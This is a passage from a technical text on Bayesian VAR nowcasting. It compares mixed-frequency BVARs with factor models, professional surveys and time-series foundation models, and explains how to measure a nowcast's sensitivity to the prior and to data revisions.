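Schorfheide and Song's nowcasts came close to this for GDP growth, inflation and unemployment. The federal funds rate rarely landed in either tail of its predicted distributions, which suggests they were too wide. At horizons of a year or more, the model tended to predict too much growth and too little unemployment. With only about 50 quarters, though, this check detects only large faults. Even for a perfect model, the share of outcomes in each fifth would vary by chance, with a standard error of almost 6 percentage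 points.

### The gain from monthly data

The table shows how far the RMSE of Schorfheide and Song's nowcasts was below that of the quarterly VAR, in percent.

| Series | End of first month | End of second month | End of third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 15 | 15 | 27 |
| Inflation | About 10 | Between 40 and 80 | 70 |
| Unemployment rate | About 10 | 40 | 65 |
| Federal funds rate | 60 | 80 | 100 |

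Much of the gain for the monthly series comes from already knowing some or all of the monthly values in the quarterly average. By the end of the third month, the forecaster knows two of the quarter's three unemployment rates and all three values of the federal funds rate. GDP is the harder test because the forecaster knows no part of it in advance.

The RMSE for GDP growth was 2.3 percentage points at the end of the first and second months and 2.0 at the end of the third, so the first month of activity data made no measurable difference. The 15 percent advantage at the end of the first month must have other sources. The monthly model's data included that month's interest rates and share prices, and also showed whether the previous quarter had ended more strongly than it began.

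The benefit was greater for the parts of GDP that the monthly series could track. For fixed investment, the RMSE fell from 6.9 points at the end of the first month to 5.6 at the end of the third. For government expenditure, it stayed at about 3.2, which is unsurprising because none of the eight monthly series measures government activity.

The advantage also faded quickly with the horizon. For growth in the following quarter, the RMSE was 3.2 points for forecasts made in the first two months of the current quarter and 2.7 for those made in the third. By three quarters after the current one, it was about 3.5 in every group, and the quarterly VAR was just as accurate. The gain for inflation disappeared after the current quarter, but the gains for unemployment and interest rates lasted longer. A forecaster who cares only about growth a year or two ahead can therefore use a quarterly model.

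### MIDAS regressions and Federal Reserve staff

Schorfheide and Song also compared their approach with MIDAS regressions. A regression with all their indicators would have had too many coefficients, so they used one of the eight monthly series at a time. For each series, they estimated a two-variable mixed-frequency VAR and a set of unrestricted MIDAS regressions.

With six of the eight indicators, the VAR was more accurate at some horizons and no worse at the others. MIDAS was slightly better with the federal funds rate and consumer prices. The gap between the methods was about the same in all three months, which suggests that both used new monthly figures equally well. The VAR's overall advantage may come from shrinkage, because Schorfheide and Song estimated the MIDAS regressions by least squares with up to 11 coefficients and no prior.

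A harder comparison was with the Greenbook, the forecast that Federal Reserve staff prepared before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The comparison covered 63 forecast dates from March 1997 to December 2004. Many of these dates fell mid-month, so Schorfheide and Song estimated that month's average interest rates and share prices from the daily figures available by then, assuming the latest value would persist.

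The VAR nowcast unemployment as accurately as the staff did, but the staff forecast inflation better at every horizon. Schorfheide and Song call the VAR less accurate for current-quarter GDP growth in their main text, but describe the RMSEs as roughly equal in the appendix that contains the comparison. From the third quarter of the forecast onward, the VAR was more accurate for GDP growth and the staff were more accurate for unemployment.

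They also tried a simple alternative to a mixed-frequency model, inserting the staff's nowcasts of growth, inflation and unemployment into the quarterly VAR as if they were data. This improved the growth and inflation forecasts only for the current quarter. The unemployment forecasts improved at longer horizons too, and became about as accurate as those of the mixed-frequency VAR. An institution with good judgemental nowcasts can therefore get some of the benefit without a monthly model.

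### The miss of late 2008

In the fourth quarter of 2008, US GDP fell by about 2 percent, or 8 percent at an annual rate. This outcome lay outside the mixed-frequency VAR's 90 percent interval in October, November and even December. Private forecasters in the Blue Chip survey and models based on economic theory also missed the size of the fall.

Monthly data helped nonetheless. In December the quarterly VAR still did not forecast a severe downturn, because its latest data were for the third quarter. Revisions to those data had changed its forecasts only slightly. The mixed-frequency VAR's forecasts were far more pessimistic by then. Its inflation forecast also reflected the fall in consumer prices by November, while the quarterly VAR's inflation forecast hardly changed.

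A 90 percent interval should miss about five outcomes in 50, so one miss is no evidence against the model. But the miss came in the quarter when users most needed a good nowcast. A model with constant shock variances, estimated mostly on calmer years, assigns very little probability to a fall of that size. Both VARs did predict the recovery well, with growth of about 1 percent in the second half of 2009.

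### Three BVARs and a factor model

The dynamic factor model was the standard tool for nowcasting before BVARs came into use. It assumes that a few unobserved common forces, such as the business cycle, drive most of the movement in all the series. Cimadomo and colleagues compared the New York Fed's published nowcasts, which come from such a model, with nowcasts from the state-space, stacked and cube-root BVARs over 53 quarters.

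All three BVARs were about as accurate as the factor model, and their nowcasts were highly correlated with the factor model's. At the start of a quarter, a quarterly BVAR and a simple model based only on past GDP did just as well. By the middle of the second month, both were clearly less accurate. The quarterly BVAR partly caught up in the 14th week, when interest rates and business surveys for the whole quarter became available.

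The BVARs' log scores also improved over the quarter, mainly because the point forecasts improved and only a little because the distributions narrowed. The factor model is missing from the log score comparison because the New York Fed has not published its past forecast distributions.

The state-space form's one weakness was a jump in its RMSE in the fifth week of the quarter, caused by large errors in just two quarters, the first and second of 2009. The previous quarter's GDP is usually published around that week. The steep falls reported for the preceding quarters may have led the model to predict further falls.

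Two bad quarters are enough to produce a visible jump in the RMSE. If a model's error is typically 2 points but is 5 points in two of 53 quarters, the RMSE rises from 2.0 to 2.2. The jump is therefore weak evidence against the state-space form in general, but it is a reason for caution when a new GDP figure is extreme.

### A large stacked model against the surveys

McCracken and colleagues tested their stacked VAR with 37 variables and a smaller version with 16, which used only five monthly indicators: a manufacturing survey, payroll employment, industrial production, retail sales and housing starts. They also built separate regressions for GDP growth, similar to those in earlier work by Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, and compared all the models with two surveys of professional forecasters. The table gives the RMSE of forecasts made just after each month's employment report, for GDP growth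 from the second quarter of 1992 to the first quarter of 2017.

| Forecast | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month after the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Chip survey | 1.60 | 1.46 | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.77 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Stacked VAR, 16 variables | 1.80 | 1.78 | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| Stacked VAR, 37 variables | 2.08 | 1.81 | 1.57 | 1.53 |
| Separate regressions, few indicators | 1.85 | 1.92 | 1.62 | 1.43 |
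| Separate regressions, many indicators | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| GDP's own past only | 1.99 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

The Blue Chip survey was the most accurate in every month except the second, when it and the Survey of Professional Forecasters were almost equally accurate. In the last column, the small VAR has a lower error than the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but the comparison favors the VAR because that survey appears only once a quarter, in the second month, and its forecasts were two months old by then. The Blue Chip survey comes out monthly, and its error at that point was about 25% lower than the small VAR's.

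The large model was noisier. In the earlier test period, from 1985 to 2011, its RMSE rose from 1.66 in the third month of the quarter to 1.82 in the month after it, even though more data were available by then. The covariances between shocks, which the usual prior hardly shrinks, may explain this. A model with 37 variables has 703 variances and covariances to estimate, and the first vintages contained only about 60 quarters.

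The large model, however, usually had the best CRPS. In the second month it scored 2.16, against 2.29 for the small version and 3.04 for the model based only on GDP's own past. The ranking of the two VARs therefore depends on whether the user wants a single number or a distribution.

These scores are puzzlingly high, because the CRPS of a well-calibrated normal forecast should be little more than half its RMSE. A score of 3.04 with an RMSE of 1.84 would require a forecast standard deviation of around 12 percentage points, which is implausible for GDP growth. The scores may be on a different scale, in which case the ratios between models still hold.

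Most of the statistically significant differences in RMSE were between a model and a survey rather than between two models. For GDP growth four quarters ahead, the small VAR, both surveys and the model that used only past GDP all had RMSEs close to 2.0, while the large VAR's was about 2.3. Both VARs did better for industrial production, beating the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most points in the quarter.

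These RMSEs are lower than Schorfheide and Song's 2.0 for a nowcast at the end of the third month. The difference in target alone could explain the gap, since an RMSE of 1.4 against the advance estimate, combined with a revision of 1.5, gives 2.05 against a later vintage. The test periods also differ, so one cannot tell from these figures which VAR is better.

### BVARs against foundation models

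The newest competing models are time-series foundation models, which are neural networks trained on a very large collection of series and then used to forecast new ones without being estimated on them. Testing them on past data is difficult. If a network was trained on data up to 2024, its training data may include the outcomes it has to forecast for 2008, possibly in revised form.

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) built MACROCAST, a foundation model that avoids both problems. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series that contain no economic data. Then, for each monthly vintage, they estimated BVARs, factor models and single-series models on the data available at the time, and trained the network further on data simulated from these models and on reshuffled blocks of the vintage itself. This further training takes about nine minutes per vintage because the model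 has only one million parameters. Of the 2,100 simulated or reshuffled data sets for each vintage, 500 come from BVARs, so MACROCAST is trained partly on the output of the method it is compared with.

The real-time test covered 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024. Carriero and colleagues measured errors against the vintage published about six months after each target month and left out forecasts for January to June 2020. The table gives the RMSE of forecasts for the current month, relative to the RMSE of an equation that predicts each series from its own last value. Chronos-2 and Moirai2-Small are general-purpose foundation models.

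| Series | BVAR | Factor model | Chronos-2 | Moirai2-Small | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Capacity utilization | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Payroll employment | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Federal funds rate | 1.65 | 1.38 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Median of all 123 series | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

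The BVAR had the best nowcasts for three of the five headline series but did very badly on the federal funds rate. Carriero and colleagues link this to having converted the series to stationary form before estimation. Schorfheide and Song kept interest rates in levels and did not have this problem.

One month ahead, MACROCAST beat the simple equation for about 86 percent of the series, compared with 53 percent for the BVAR. Twelve months ahead, the shares were 75 and 17 percent. MACROCAST's advantage over the simple equation was largest around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, but it forecast the federal funds rate less accurately than that equation when the Federal Reserve raised rates steadily in 2022 and 2023.

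This test used a fairly plain BVAR. Where a series was a month late, Carriero and colleagues carried its last value forward instead of using a filter to estimate the missing figure from the other series. They excluded early 2020 from the scoring but apparently kept those months in the expanding estimation sample, where they can distort a BVAR with constant shock variances. A BVAR with the remedies developed since 2020 might have done better.

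Carriero and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Guerron-Quintana and colleagues in which Chronos-2 beat BVARs on average, especially during crises. That study did not rule out that Chronos-2's training data included the outcomes, which would help most during crises. MACROCAST's results are stronger evidence because its training rules this out, but they cover only monthly series. Carriero and colleagues leave mixed-frequency data to future work, so their test does not show whether a foundation model can beat a mixed-frequency BVAR at nowcasting GDP.

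## Measuring how far the nowcast depends on the prior

Accuracy tests average over many quarters, but someone reading this month's nowcast of 2.4 percent may want to know whether another reasonable prior would have given 2.3 or 1.5. A forecaster can find out by re-estimating the model with several priors, by calculating how steeply the nowcast changes with each hyperparameter, or by switching to a different type of prior. Each method takes more programming than the one before.

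### Re-estimating over a grid of priors

The simplest check is to keep the data vintage fixed and rerun the sampler with, say, half and twice the usual prior standard deviations. This needs no new code and works for large changes as well as small ones, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters. Three values for each of five hyperparameters make 243 combinations. Changing one hyperparameter at a time takes only 11 runs, but it misses interactions, such as a loose setting for overall tightness compensating for a fast lag decay.

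Simulation noise can also hide small effects of the prior. With a predictive standard deviation of 2 points and 10,000 independent draws per run, the difference between two nowcasts has a standard error of 0.028 points. Using the same random numbers in both runs cancels most of this noise, because the draws then differ only through the prior.

Rerunning the sampler with a slightly different prior can give very unstable results if the sampler generates candidate values and rejects some of them, as Chan, Jacobi and Zhu (2018) explain in *How Sensitive Are VAR Forecasts to Prior Hyperparameters?*. A tiny change in the prior can turn an accepted candidate into a rejected one, which makes the draw jump. The change must also be large enough for its effect to be distinguishable from noise, but small enough to measure the slope at the original prior.

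### Differentiating the Gibbs sampler

Chan and colleagues calculate the slope directly by automatic differentiation, the chain-rule method that also finds the maximum of the marginal likelihood. The computer runs the Gibbs sampler once and keeps track of how each number it produces would respond to a small change in the prior:

1. It draws standard normal random numbers, z. They do not depend on the prior, so their slope is zero.
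2. It calculates the coefficients as their posterior mean plus their posterior spread times z. The prior affects both the mean and the spread, so each coefficient has a slope.
3. It draws the shock covariances Σ from other random numbers and the VAR's residuals. The residuals depend on the coefficients, so Σ has a slope too.
4. It applies the coefficients to the latest data and adds a random shock, which gives a forecast and its slope.
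5. It starts the next round from the new Σ and its slope.

The average slope over all the retained rounds is the slope of the point forecast. One run gives the slopes for every hyperparameter.

The earlier coefficient has a least-squares estimate of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.2. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 0.04, its posterior mean is 0.20 and its posterior standard deviation is 0.14. Their slopes, or derivatives with respect to the prior variance, are 2.5 and 0.88. A draw one standard deviation above the mean (z = 1) gives a coefficient of 0.34 with a slope of 3.38, and a draw one standard deviation below it (z = −1) gives 0.06 with a slope of 1.62. If the lagged variable is 2 points above its average, the forecasts are 0.68 and 0.12, with slopes of 6.8 and 3.2. The forecast slope averages 5 over many draws, so raising the prior variance from 0.04 to 0.05 would raise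 the forecast by about 0.05.

Measuring how a forecast interval responds to the prior takes an extra step, because the computer finds the interval's limits by sorting the draws, and sorting has no useful derivative. Chan and colleagues instead calculate how much probability moves across a limit when the prior changes, and divide it by the density at that limit. If a looser prior reduces the probability below the lower limit by 0.01 and the density at the limit is 0.1 per point, the limit rises by 0.1 points.

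### Why a slope describes only small changes

The posterior mean in this example levels off as the prior loosens because it can't exceed the least-squares estimate of 0.40, whereas a straight line drawn from the starting point keeps rising. The table compares the actual posterior mean with two predictions based on the slope at a prior standard deviation of 0.2, one using the absolute change in the prior variance and the other using the change in its logarithm.

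| Prior standard deviation | Prior variance | Actual posterior mean | Predicted from absolute change | Predicted from change in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 2.60 | 0.52 |

Both predictions are accurate when the variance changes by 0.01. At four times the original variance, the absolute version predicts an impossible 0.50, while the logarithmic version is still close. At 25 times the original variance, neither prediction is useful.

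Chan and colleagues found the same limitation in a quarterly VAR with inflation, GDP growth and the federal funds rate. The slope at a tightness variance of 0.04 implied that raising the variance to 0.05 would add 4.2 to the log marginal likelihood. Re-estimating the model gave an increase of 3.6, closer to the 3.8 implied by the slope with respect to the log of the variance. The slope was large and positive at variances below 0.1 but small, and in places negative, above 0.15. A forecaster who extrapolated from 0.04 to these higher variances would therefore have expected large gains that did not exist.

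Slopes are more reliable for checking whether a conclusion could change. In the same data, a VAR that allowed for occasional large shocks had a log marginal likelihood 94.5 points higher than the ordinary VAR's. Halving the tightness variance would lower the two models' log marginal likelihoods by about 9 and 8 points respectively, so it could not change their order.

### Slopes for a three-variable VAR

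In the 2018 study, Chan and colleagues used a quarterly VAR with GDP growth, an interest rate and the unemployment rate. They forecast from the end of 2017 twice, first with data starting in the third quarter of 1954 and then with data starting in the third quarter of 1989. Based on the study's slopes, the forecasts for the next quarter would change by the percentage points shown in the table if the tightness variance rose from 0.04 to 0.05.

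| Forecast | Data from 1954 | Data from 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −0.026 | −0.24 |
| Interest rate | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.04 | 0.4 |

This modest loosening raises the prior standard deviations by 12 percent. With the full sample, it hardly matters for a GDP growth forecast of around 3 percent. With the shorter sample, it would change the first decimal place of the growth forecast, and 0.4 points is a very large change for unemployment one quarter ahead.

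The other two hyperparameters, which control the shrinkage of the intercepts and the prior mean of the shock covariances, had little effect. Their slopes are per unit, but their starting values are 100 and 1, so a fair comparison raises each by the same 25 percent. In the full sample, either increase would move the forecasts by well under a hundredth of a point. The limits of the 68 percent forecast intervals were about as sensitive as the point forecasts, even to the covariance hyperparameter, which one might expect to affect mainly the width of the interval.

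A shorter sample makes the prior more influential, but that alone cannot explain a tenfold increase. For a single coefficient,

slope of posterior mean = (data estimate − prior mean) × s² / (τ² + s²)²

where s is the standard error of the data estimate and τ² is the prior variance. Going from 254 quarters to 114 multiplies s² by about 2.2, so the slope can rise by at most that factor if nothing else changes. The rest must come from what the later data contain. Interest rates varied much less after 1989, for example, which makes their effects harder to estimate.

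In the formula, the slope also depends on the prior mean. Chan and colleagues shrink every coefficient toward 0, although unemployment and the interest rate enter the model in levels and are very persistent. If the data estimate for the first own lag is 0.95, it is 0.95 away from a prior mean of 0 but only 0.05 from a random-walk prior mean of 1, so the slope would be 19 times smaller with the random-walk prior.

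Their prior also has an unusual scale. The variance for lag l of variable r is

κ₁ / (l² × ŝᵣ)

where κ₁ is the tightness variance and ŝᵣ is the residual variance of r. Unlike the Minnesota formula of Cimadomo and colleagues, it does not multiply by the shock variance of the variable being forecast. The prior for a variable's own lags therefore depends on its units. Measuring GDP growth at a quarterly instead of an annual rate would make the prior variance of its own lags 16 times larger. The sizes in the table may therefore not carry over to a more conventional prior.

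They also cover only one forecast date, in late 2017, when the economy was calm. A change in a coefficient affects the forecast in proportion to how far the lagged variable is from its average, so the same prior can matter much more in a crisis than in a calm quarter.

### Sensitivity at longer horizons

Chan and colleagues found that sensitivity to the prior tended to fall as the forecast horizon lengthened, especially in the shorter sample. They suggest this is probably because long-range forecasts approach the long-run mean, which the data usually determine more precisely than they do individual coefficients.

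Suppose GDP growth averages 3 percent and is now 1 percent. If the coefficient on lagged growth is 0.4, the intercept must be 1.8 to keep the long-run mean at 3, and the forecast for the next quarter is 2.2 percent. If a tighter prior lowers the coefficient to 0.3, the intercept rises to 2.1 and the forecast to 2.4 percent. Four quarters ahead, the two forecasts differ by less than 0.04 percentage points. The intercept can adjust in this way because the prior barely restricts it.

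For a persistent series, sensitivity to the prior can rise before it falls as the forecast horizon lengthens. If unemployment averages 6 percent and is now 4 percent, autoregressive coefficients of 0.9 and 0.8 give forecasts of 4.2 and 4.4 percent for the next quarter, a gap of 0.2 points. Five quarters ahead, the forecasts are 4.8 and 5.3 percent, a gap of 0.5 points. The gap almost disappears only after about ten years.

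The horizon has the opposite effect when the prior concerns the long-run mean itself, as the steady-state prior does.

### What simple choices cost in accuracy

Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2011), in *Bayesian VARs*, asked how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using simple, conventional settings. They forecast 18 monthly US series up to 12 months ahead, from 1986 to 2010, in a pseudo real-time test. Their baseline was a growth-rate BVAR with one lag and a tightness variance of 0.1. For each change to this baseline, the table gives the RMSE relative to the baseline's, across all series and horizons.

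| Change to the baseline | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness chosen by marginal likelihood | 1.000 | 0.907 | 1.209 |
| Lag length chosen by marginal likelihood | 0.984 | 0.895 | 1.036 |
| Both chosen by marginal likelihood | 0.980 | 0.790 | 1.205 |
| 12 lags instead of 1 | 0.964 | 0.748 | 1.129 |
| Prior variance on other variables' lags cut by 80 percent | 1.002 | 0.594 | 1.152 |
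| Longer forecasts simulated in full | 0.998 | 0.992 | 1.003 |

The marginal likelihood selected a tightness variance of 0.25 or 0.3, about three times the baseline value, and average accuracy did not change at all. The averages conceal large effects on individual series, however. The federal funds rate had both of the extreme results for changes in shrinkage. Choosing the tightness by marginal likelihood raised its RMSE five months ahead by 21 percent, and cutting the variance on other variables' lags reduced its RMSE one month ahead by 41 percent. (The version with the cut also treats the shocks as uncorrelated, with known variances.)

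In a large model, having some shrinkage from the prior matters much more than choosing among reasonable amounts of it. With one lag, least squares, which applies no shrinkage, was as accurate on average as the BVAR. With three lags, its RMSE was 15 percent higher than that of a BVAR with the same number of lags, and with 12 lags it was about twice as high.

Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2012) revised the study under the same title, with a new baseline in levels. The new baseline has 13 lags, a tightness of 0.2 as a standard deviation, and both the sum-of-coefficients and dummy-initial-observation priors. Choosing the tightness by marginal likelihood gave 0.15 at every forecast date, which lowered the RMSE by an average of 1.4 percent and raised the log score by about 0.005. Choosing the lag length as well brought the average reduction in RMSE to 3.3 percent.

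The two long-run priors mattered more. The models in levels and growth rates were about equally accurate on average with these priors, but without them the levels model's RMSE was about 11 percent higher than the growth-rate model's. Trying several values of overall tightness would not have revealed this difference.

Carriero and colleagues suggest that the conventional values do well because forecasters settled on them largely because they forecast similar data well. They found similar results for Canada, France and the United Kingdom, but warn that the usual values may not suit models with 50 or 100 variables. They still recommend choosing the prior's tightness from the data, which takes little computation in this kind of model.

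### How forecasts can move without becoming less accurate

A prior can change individual forecasts noticeably and still leave average accuracy almost the same. Let e be the error of the original forecast (forecast minus outcome) and d the change caused by the new prior. Then

change in mean squared error = 2 × average of (e × d) + average of d²

If the changes are unrelated to the original errors, the first term is zero. Suppose the RMSE for GDP growth is 2 points and the new prior moves every forecast by 0.24 points, up in some quarters and down in others. The RMSE then rises by only 0.7 percent, to 2.014 points.

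Near the tightness that minimises the mean squared error, the first term is close to zero, because otherwise a small change in tightness could reduce the error further. Accuracy therefore barely changes with tightness there, even though each forecast may be highly sensitive to it. The nearly flat marginal likelihood surface that Schorfheide and Song found is consistent with this, but it does not show how far the nowcast would move if the tightness changed.

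The 0.4-point change in unemployment is hard to explain with this argument. In the 2011 baseline of Carriero and colleagues, the RMSE for unemployment three months ahead was 0.24 points. Changing every forecast by 0.4 points, in directions unrelated to the forecast errors, would raise it to 0.47. Either the slope at the end of 2017 was unusually steep, or the prior in the shorter sample was far from the best one for unemployment. A forecaster who finds such a slope should reconsider the prior instead of assuming that the alternatives are equally good.

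### Comparing families of priors

Changing a prior's tightness does not show how the nowcast would change under a prior of a different shape. In the earlier comparison, a normal prior shrank estimates of 0.05 and 0.80 to 0.025 and 0.40, while a global-local prior shrank them to 0.004 and 0.77. The two forecasts differ by 0.02 points if only the first predictor is 1 point above its average this month, and by 0.37 points if only the second is. The prior's shape therefore matters most when a variable with a large coefficient has an unusual value.

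A useful comparison of prior families uses the same data, lags and treatment of the shocks, and the same method for choosing the strength of each prior. Otherwise, a difference in how strongly the priors shrink the coefficients can look like a difference between the families.

The evidence does not favour one family of priors for every purpose. *Macroeconomic Forecasting* compares three global-local priors in VARs for the G7 economies. One of them, the horseshoe, has very heavy tails that leave large coefficients almost unshrunk. It was especially useful for forecasting inflation and gave the best density forecasts for output growth and interest rates. *Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models* (2025) cites several large comparisons in which priors of this general type beat a single overall amount of shrinkage. In US data, however, *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*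 (2022) finds that whether it is better to use a prior that removes most coefficients or one that keeps many small ones depends on the variable and the period.

Other modelling choices can matter more than the family of prior. In a real-time test on Australian data, Zhang and Nguyen (2020) found that a VAR with 20 variables tended to forecast GDP growth, inflation and unemployment better than a small one. More flexible models of the shocks improved the forecasts of growth and inflation but not of unemployment. These results held under alternative priors.

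### Evidence from mixed-frequency models

Chan and colleagues computed their forecast slopes from a quarterly VAR, and Carriero and colleagues compared accuracy using a monthly one. Neither model has hidden monthly GDP or a ragged edge. No one appears to have published similar slopes for a mixed-frequency nowcast, and the existing tests measure accuracy instead.

Those tests gave different results. All three priors in the US test by Ankargren and colleagues gave equally accurate GDP nowcasts. Brave and colleagues found that their results depended strongly on the method of selecting the prior, the size of the model and the choice between levels and growth rates. The two findings are compatible, because Ankargren and colleagues kept the overall tightness at 0.2 and changed mainly the prior on the long-run means. Brave and colleagues also found their model most competitive with professional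 forecasters at medium-term horizons, where the prior may matter more than for a nowcast.

A nowcast should become less sensitive to the prior as the quarter goes on. Suppose a monthly series is 1 point above its average in the latest available month, and its lag coefficient is 0.8. If a looser prior raises the coefficient to 0.85, the forecast of the third-quarter average rises by 0.08 points when the latest figure is for June, 0.04 when it is for July and 0.02 when it is for August. Once the September figure is available, the prior has no effect on that average.

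GDP remains more sensitive, because the prior also shapes its hidden monthly values and the weight of each monthly surprise in the nowcast. A forecaster can measure these effects with a grid. Automatic differentiation should also work, because a simulation smoother likewise builds each draw of monthly GDP from random numbers, the data and the current coefficients. The program would have to carry the slopes through that step as well, which would add considerable computing time.

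### Reporting sensitivity beside a nowcast

A short sensitivity report could follow these steps:

1. Give the date of the vintage, the month of the quarter and the method used to choose the prior. Describe the prior by the standard deviations it implies for a few important coefficients.
2. Re-estimate the model on the same vintage with half and twice those standard deviations. Report the nowcast and its interval each time, together with the simulation error. For example, a nowcast of 2.4 percent might become 2.1 with the tighter prior and 2.5 with the looser one, with a simulation error of 0.03.
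3. Change the lag decay and the long-run priors separately. If slopes are available, report the effect of a 10 percent change in each hyperparameter so that readers can compare them.
4. Re-estimate with one prior from another family, choosing its strength by the same method.
5. Show how accurate each version was in past quarters, using real-time vintages and the same month of the quarter. An alternative that moves the nowcast by 0.3 points deserves attention if it has been about as accurate as the main version, and much less if it has been clearly worse.
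6. Repeat the exercise after a large data revision, because the prior also affects how the nowcast responds to revised figures.

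## Tracing what a data revision does to the nowcast

A revision can move a nowcast even when no new month of data has arrived. Croushore (2010), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Data Vintages*, gives three reasons: the forecast starts from different recent figures, the model's coefficients change when the forecaster re-estimates it, and the forecaster may choose a different specification, such as another number of lags. In a BVAR, the forecaster usually resets the prior's tightness rather than the number of lags.

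For a model with one lag, an intercept c and a coefficient φ, the change in the forecast is

φ(old) × [y(new) − y(old)] + [φ(new) − φ(old)] × y(new) + [c(new) − c(old)]

where y is the latest value. The first term is the effect of the revised data with the coefficients fixed, and the other two are the effect of re-estimation. A new tightness changes φ and c once more.

A routine revision changes only the last few figures, so it has little effect on coefficients estimated from decades of data. Annual and comprehensive revisions reach further back. In early 1995, UK data showed average growth of 0.9 percent a year for the first half of the 1990s, but by September 1998 that figure had been revised to 1.4 percent. A model estimated on the later data would have a higher long-run mean. Such large shifts in average growth are unusual. *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* (Clements and Galvão,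 2019) cites a study of 18 OECD countries in which the average absolute revision to growth rates over three years was 0.40 percentage points, but upward and downward revisions roughly cancelled out in most of the countries.

### Changing one thing at a time

Stark and Croushore (2001), in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, introduced a method they call repeated observation forecasting. They forecast the same quarter again and again from the same sample period, and change only the vintage. A mixed-frequency BVAR needs a few more steps to keep the three effects apart:

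1. Compute the nowcast from the old vintage. Save the sampler's coefficient draws, the tightness and the shock sizes that scale the prior.
2. Take the new vintage and blank out every figure that the old one did not contain. Run the simulation smoother on this data set with the saved draws. The change in the nowcast is the effect of the revised data alone, including their effect on hidden monthly GDP.
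3. Run the full sampler on the same data, with the old tightness and shock sizes. The further change is the effect of the re-estimated coefficients.
4. Choose the tightness again, recompute the shock sizes and rerun the sampler. This gives the effect of the new prior.
5. Put the blanked-out figures back. What remains is the ordinary effect of new data, surprise times weight, plus any effect of re-estimating the model on them.

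The list includes the shock sizes because the Minnesota prior takes them from the data. Without step 1, a revision could change the prior in step 3 even if λ stayed at 0.2.

Earlier methods could attribute only the effect of new observations to individual variables. *The nowcast revision analysis extended*, a 2021 article in Economics Letters, does the same for data revisions and parameter changes, so a forecaster can see whether revised employment or revised production moved the nowcast.

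### When tighter shrinkage amplifies a revision

Consider a single series, measured as a deviation from its average, in a model with one lag. The data estimate of the coefficient is 0.4, and the statistical agency raises the latest value by 1 point. If the coefficient stays fixed, the forecast for the next period rises by

w × 0.4 + (1 − w) × prior mean

where w is the weight on the data. The table shows the result for two weights and two priors.

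| Weight on the data | Prior centred on 0 | Prior centred on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (loose prior) | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 (tight prior) | 0.20 | 0.70 |

A tighter prior reduces the effect of a data revision on the forecast if the prior mean is 0 and increases it if the prior mean is 1. The lag coefficient determines how much of the revision reaches the forecast, and a tighter prior pulls that coefficient down toward 0 or up toward 1. Using a model without a prior, Stark and Croushore also show that larger lag coefficients pass more of a revision on to the forecast.

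A tight prior therefore tends to make forecasts less sensitive to data revisions in a growth-rate model, where forecasters usually shrink coefficients toward 0. In a levels model, it tends to make the forecast level more sensitive, though often only slightly. If the data estimate of the coefficient is 0.95 and the prior mean is 1, a one-point upward revision raises the forecast by 0.955 points when the data estimate has a weight of 0.9, and by 0.975 points when it has a weight of 0.5.

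The same example can show all three effects. Suppose the last two values were both 1 point above average, and the agency revises the latest one to 2 points above. The standard error of the data estimate and the prior standard deviation are both 0.2, so the data estimate gets a weight of 0.5. After the revision, a high value last period appears to predict a high value now more strongly, so the data estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.44. Suppose the forecaster then chooses a slightly looser prior, which raises the weight to 0.6.

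| Forecast, in points above average | Prior centred on 0 | Prior centred on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Revised data, old coefficient | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Re-estimated coefficient, old tightness | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| New tightness | 0.53 | 1.33 |

Re-estimation adds 0.04 points under either prior. Loosening the prior adds 0.09 points in one case and subtracts 0.11 in the other, again because the coefficient moves away from a different prior mean in each case.

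The order of the steps affects the split but not the total. If the forecaster re-estimates the coefficient before changing the starting value, then under the prior centred on 0, re-estimation accounts for 0.02 points instead of 0.04, and the revised value for 0.22 instead of 0.20. The difference is small here, but it is larger when the revision and the change in the coefficient are both large. A forecaster who tracks these effects over time should therefore keep to one order.

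### Which months the revision changes

A revision to a monthly indicator changes the GDP nowcast by changing the surprises, and later figures can offset part of the effect. In the earlier three-month example, production and GDP both followed random walks, and each 1 percent surprise in production raised estimated GDP by 0.5 percent. Production rose by 2 percent in July and then stayed level, so estimated GDP was 1 percent above June in all three months.

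Suppose the agency now raises the July figure to 3 percent above June and leaves August and September at 2. July's surprise is 1 point larger, but August now shows a 1 percent fall that the model did not forecast. Estimated GDP becomes 1.5 percent above June in July and returns to 1 percent in August and September, so the quarterly average rises by only 0.17 points. If the agency raises all three months by 1 point, August has no offsetting surprise, and the average rises by 0.5 points.

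A revision that shifts the whole level of a series, as the benchmarking of US payrolls does, can have three times the effect on the nowcast of an equally large correction to a single month. Working out the effect requires the revised figures for every month that changed.

### Levels and growth rates

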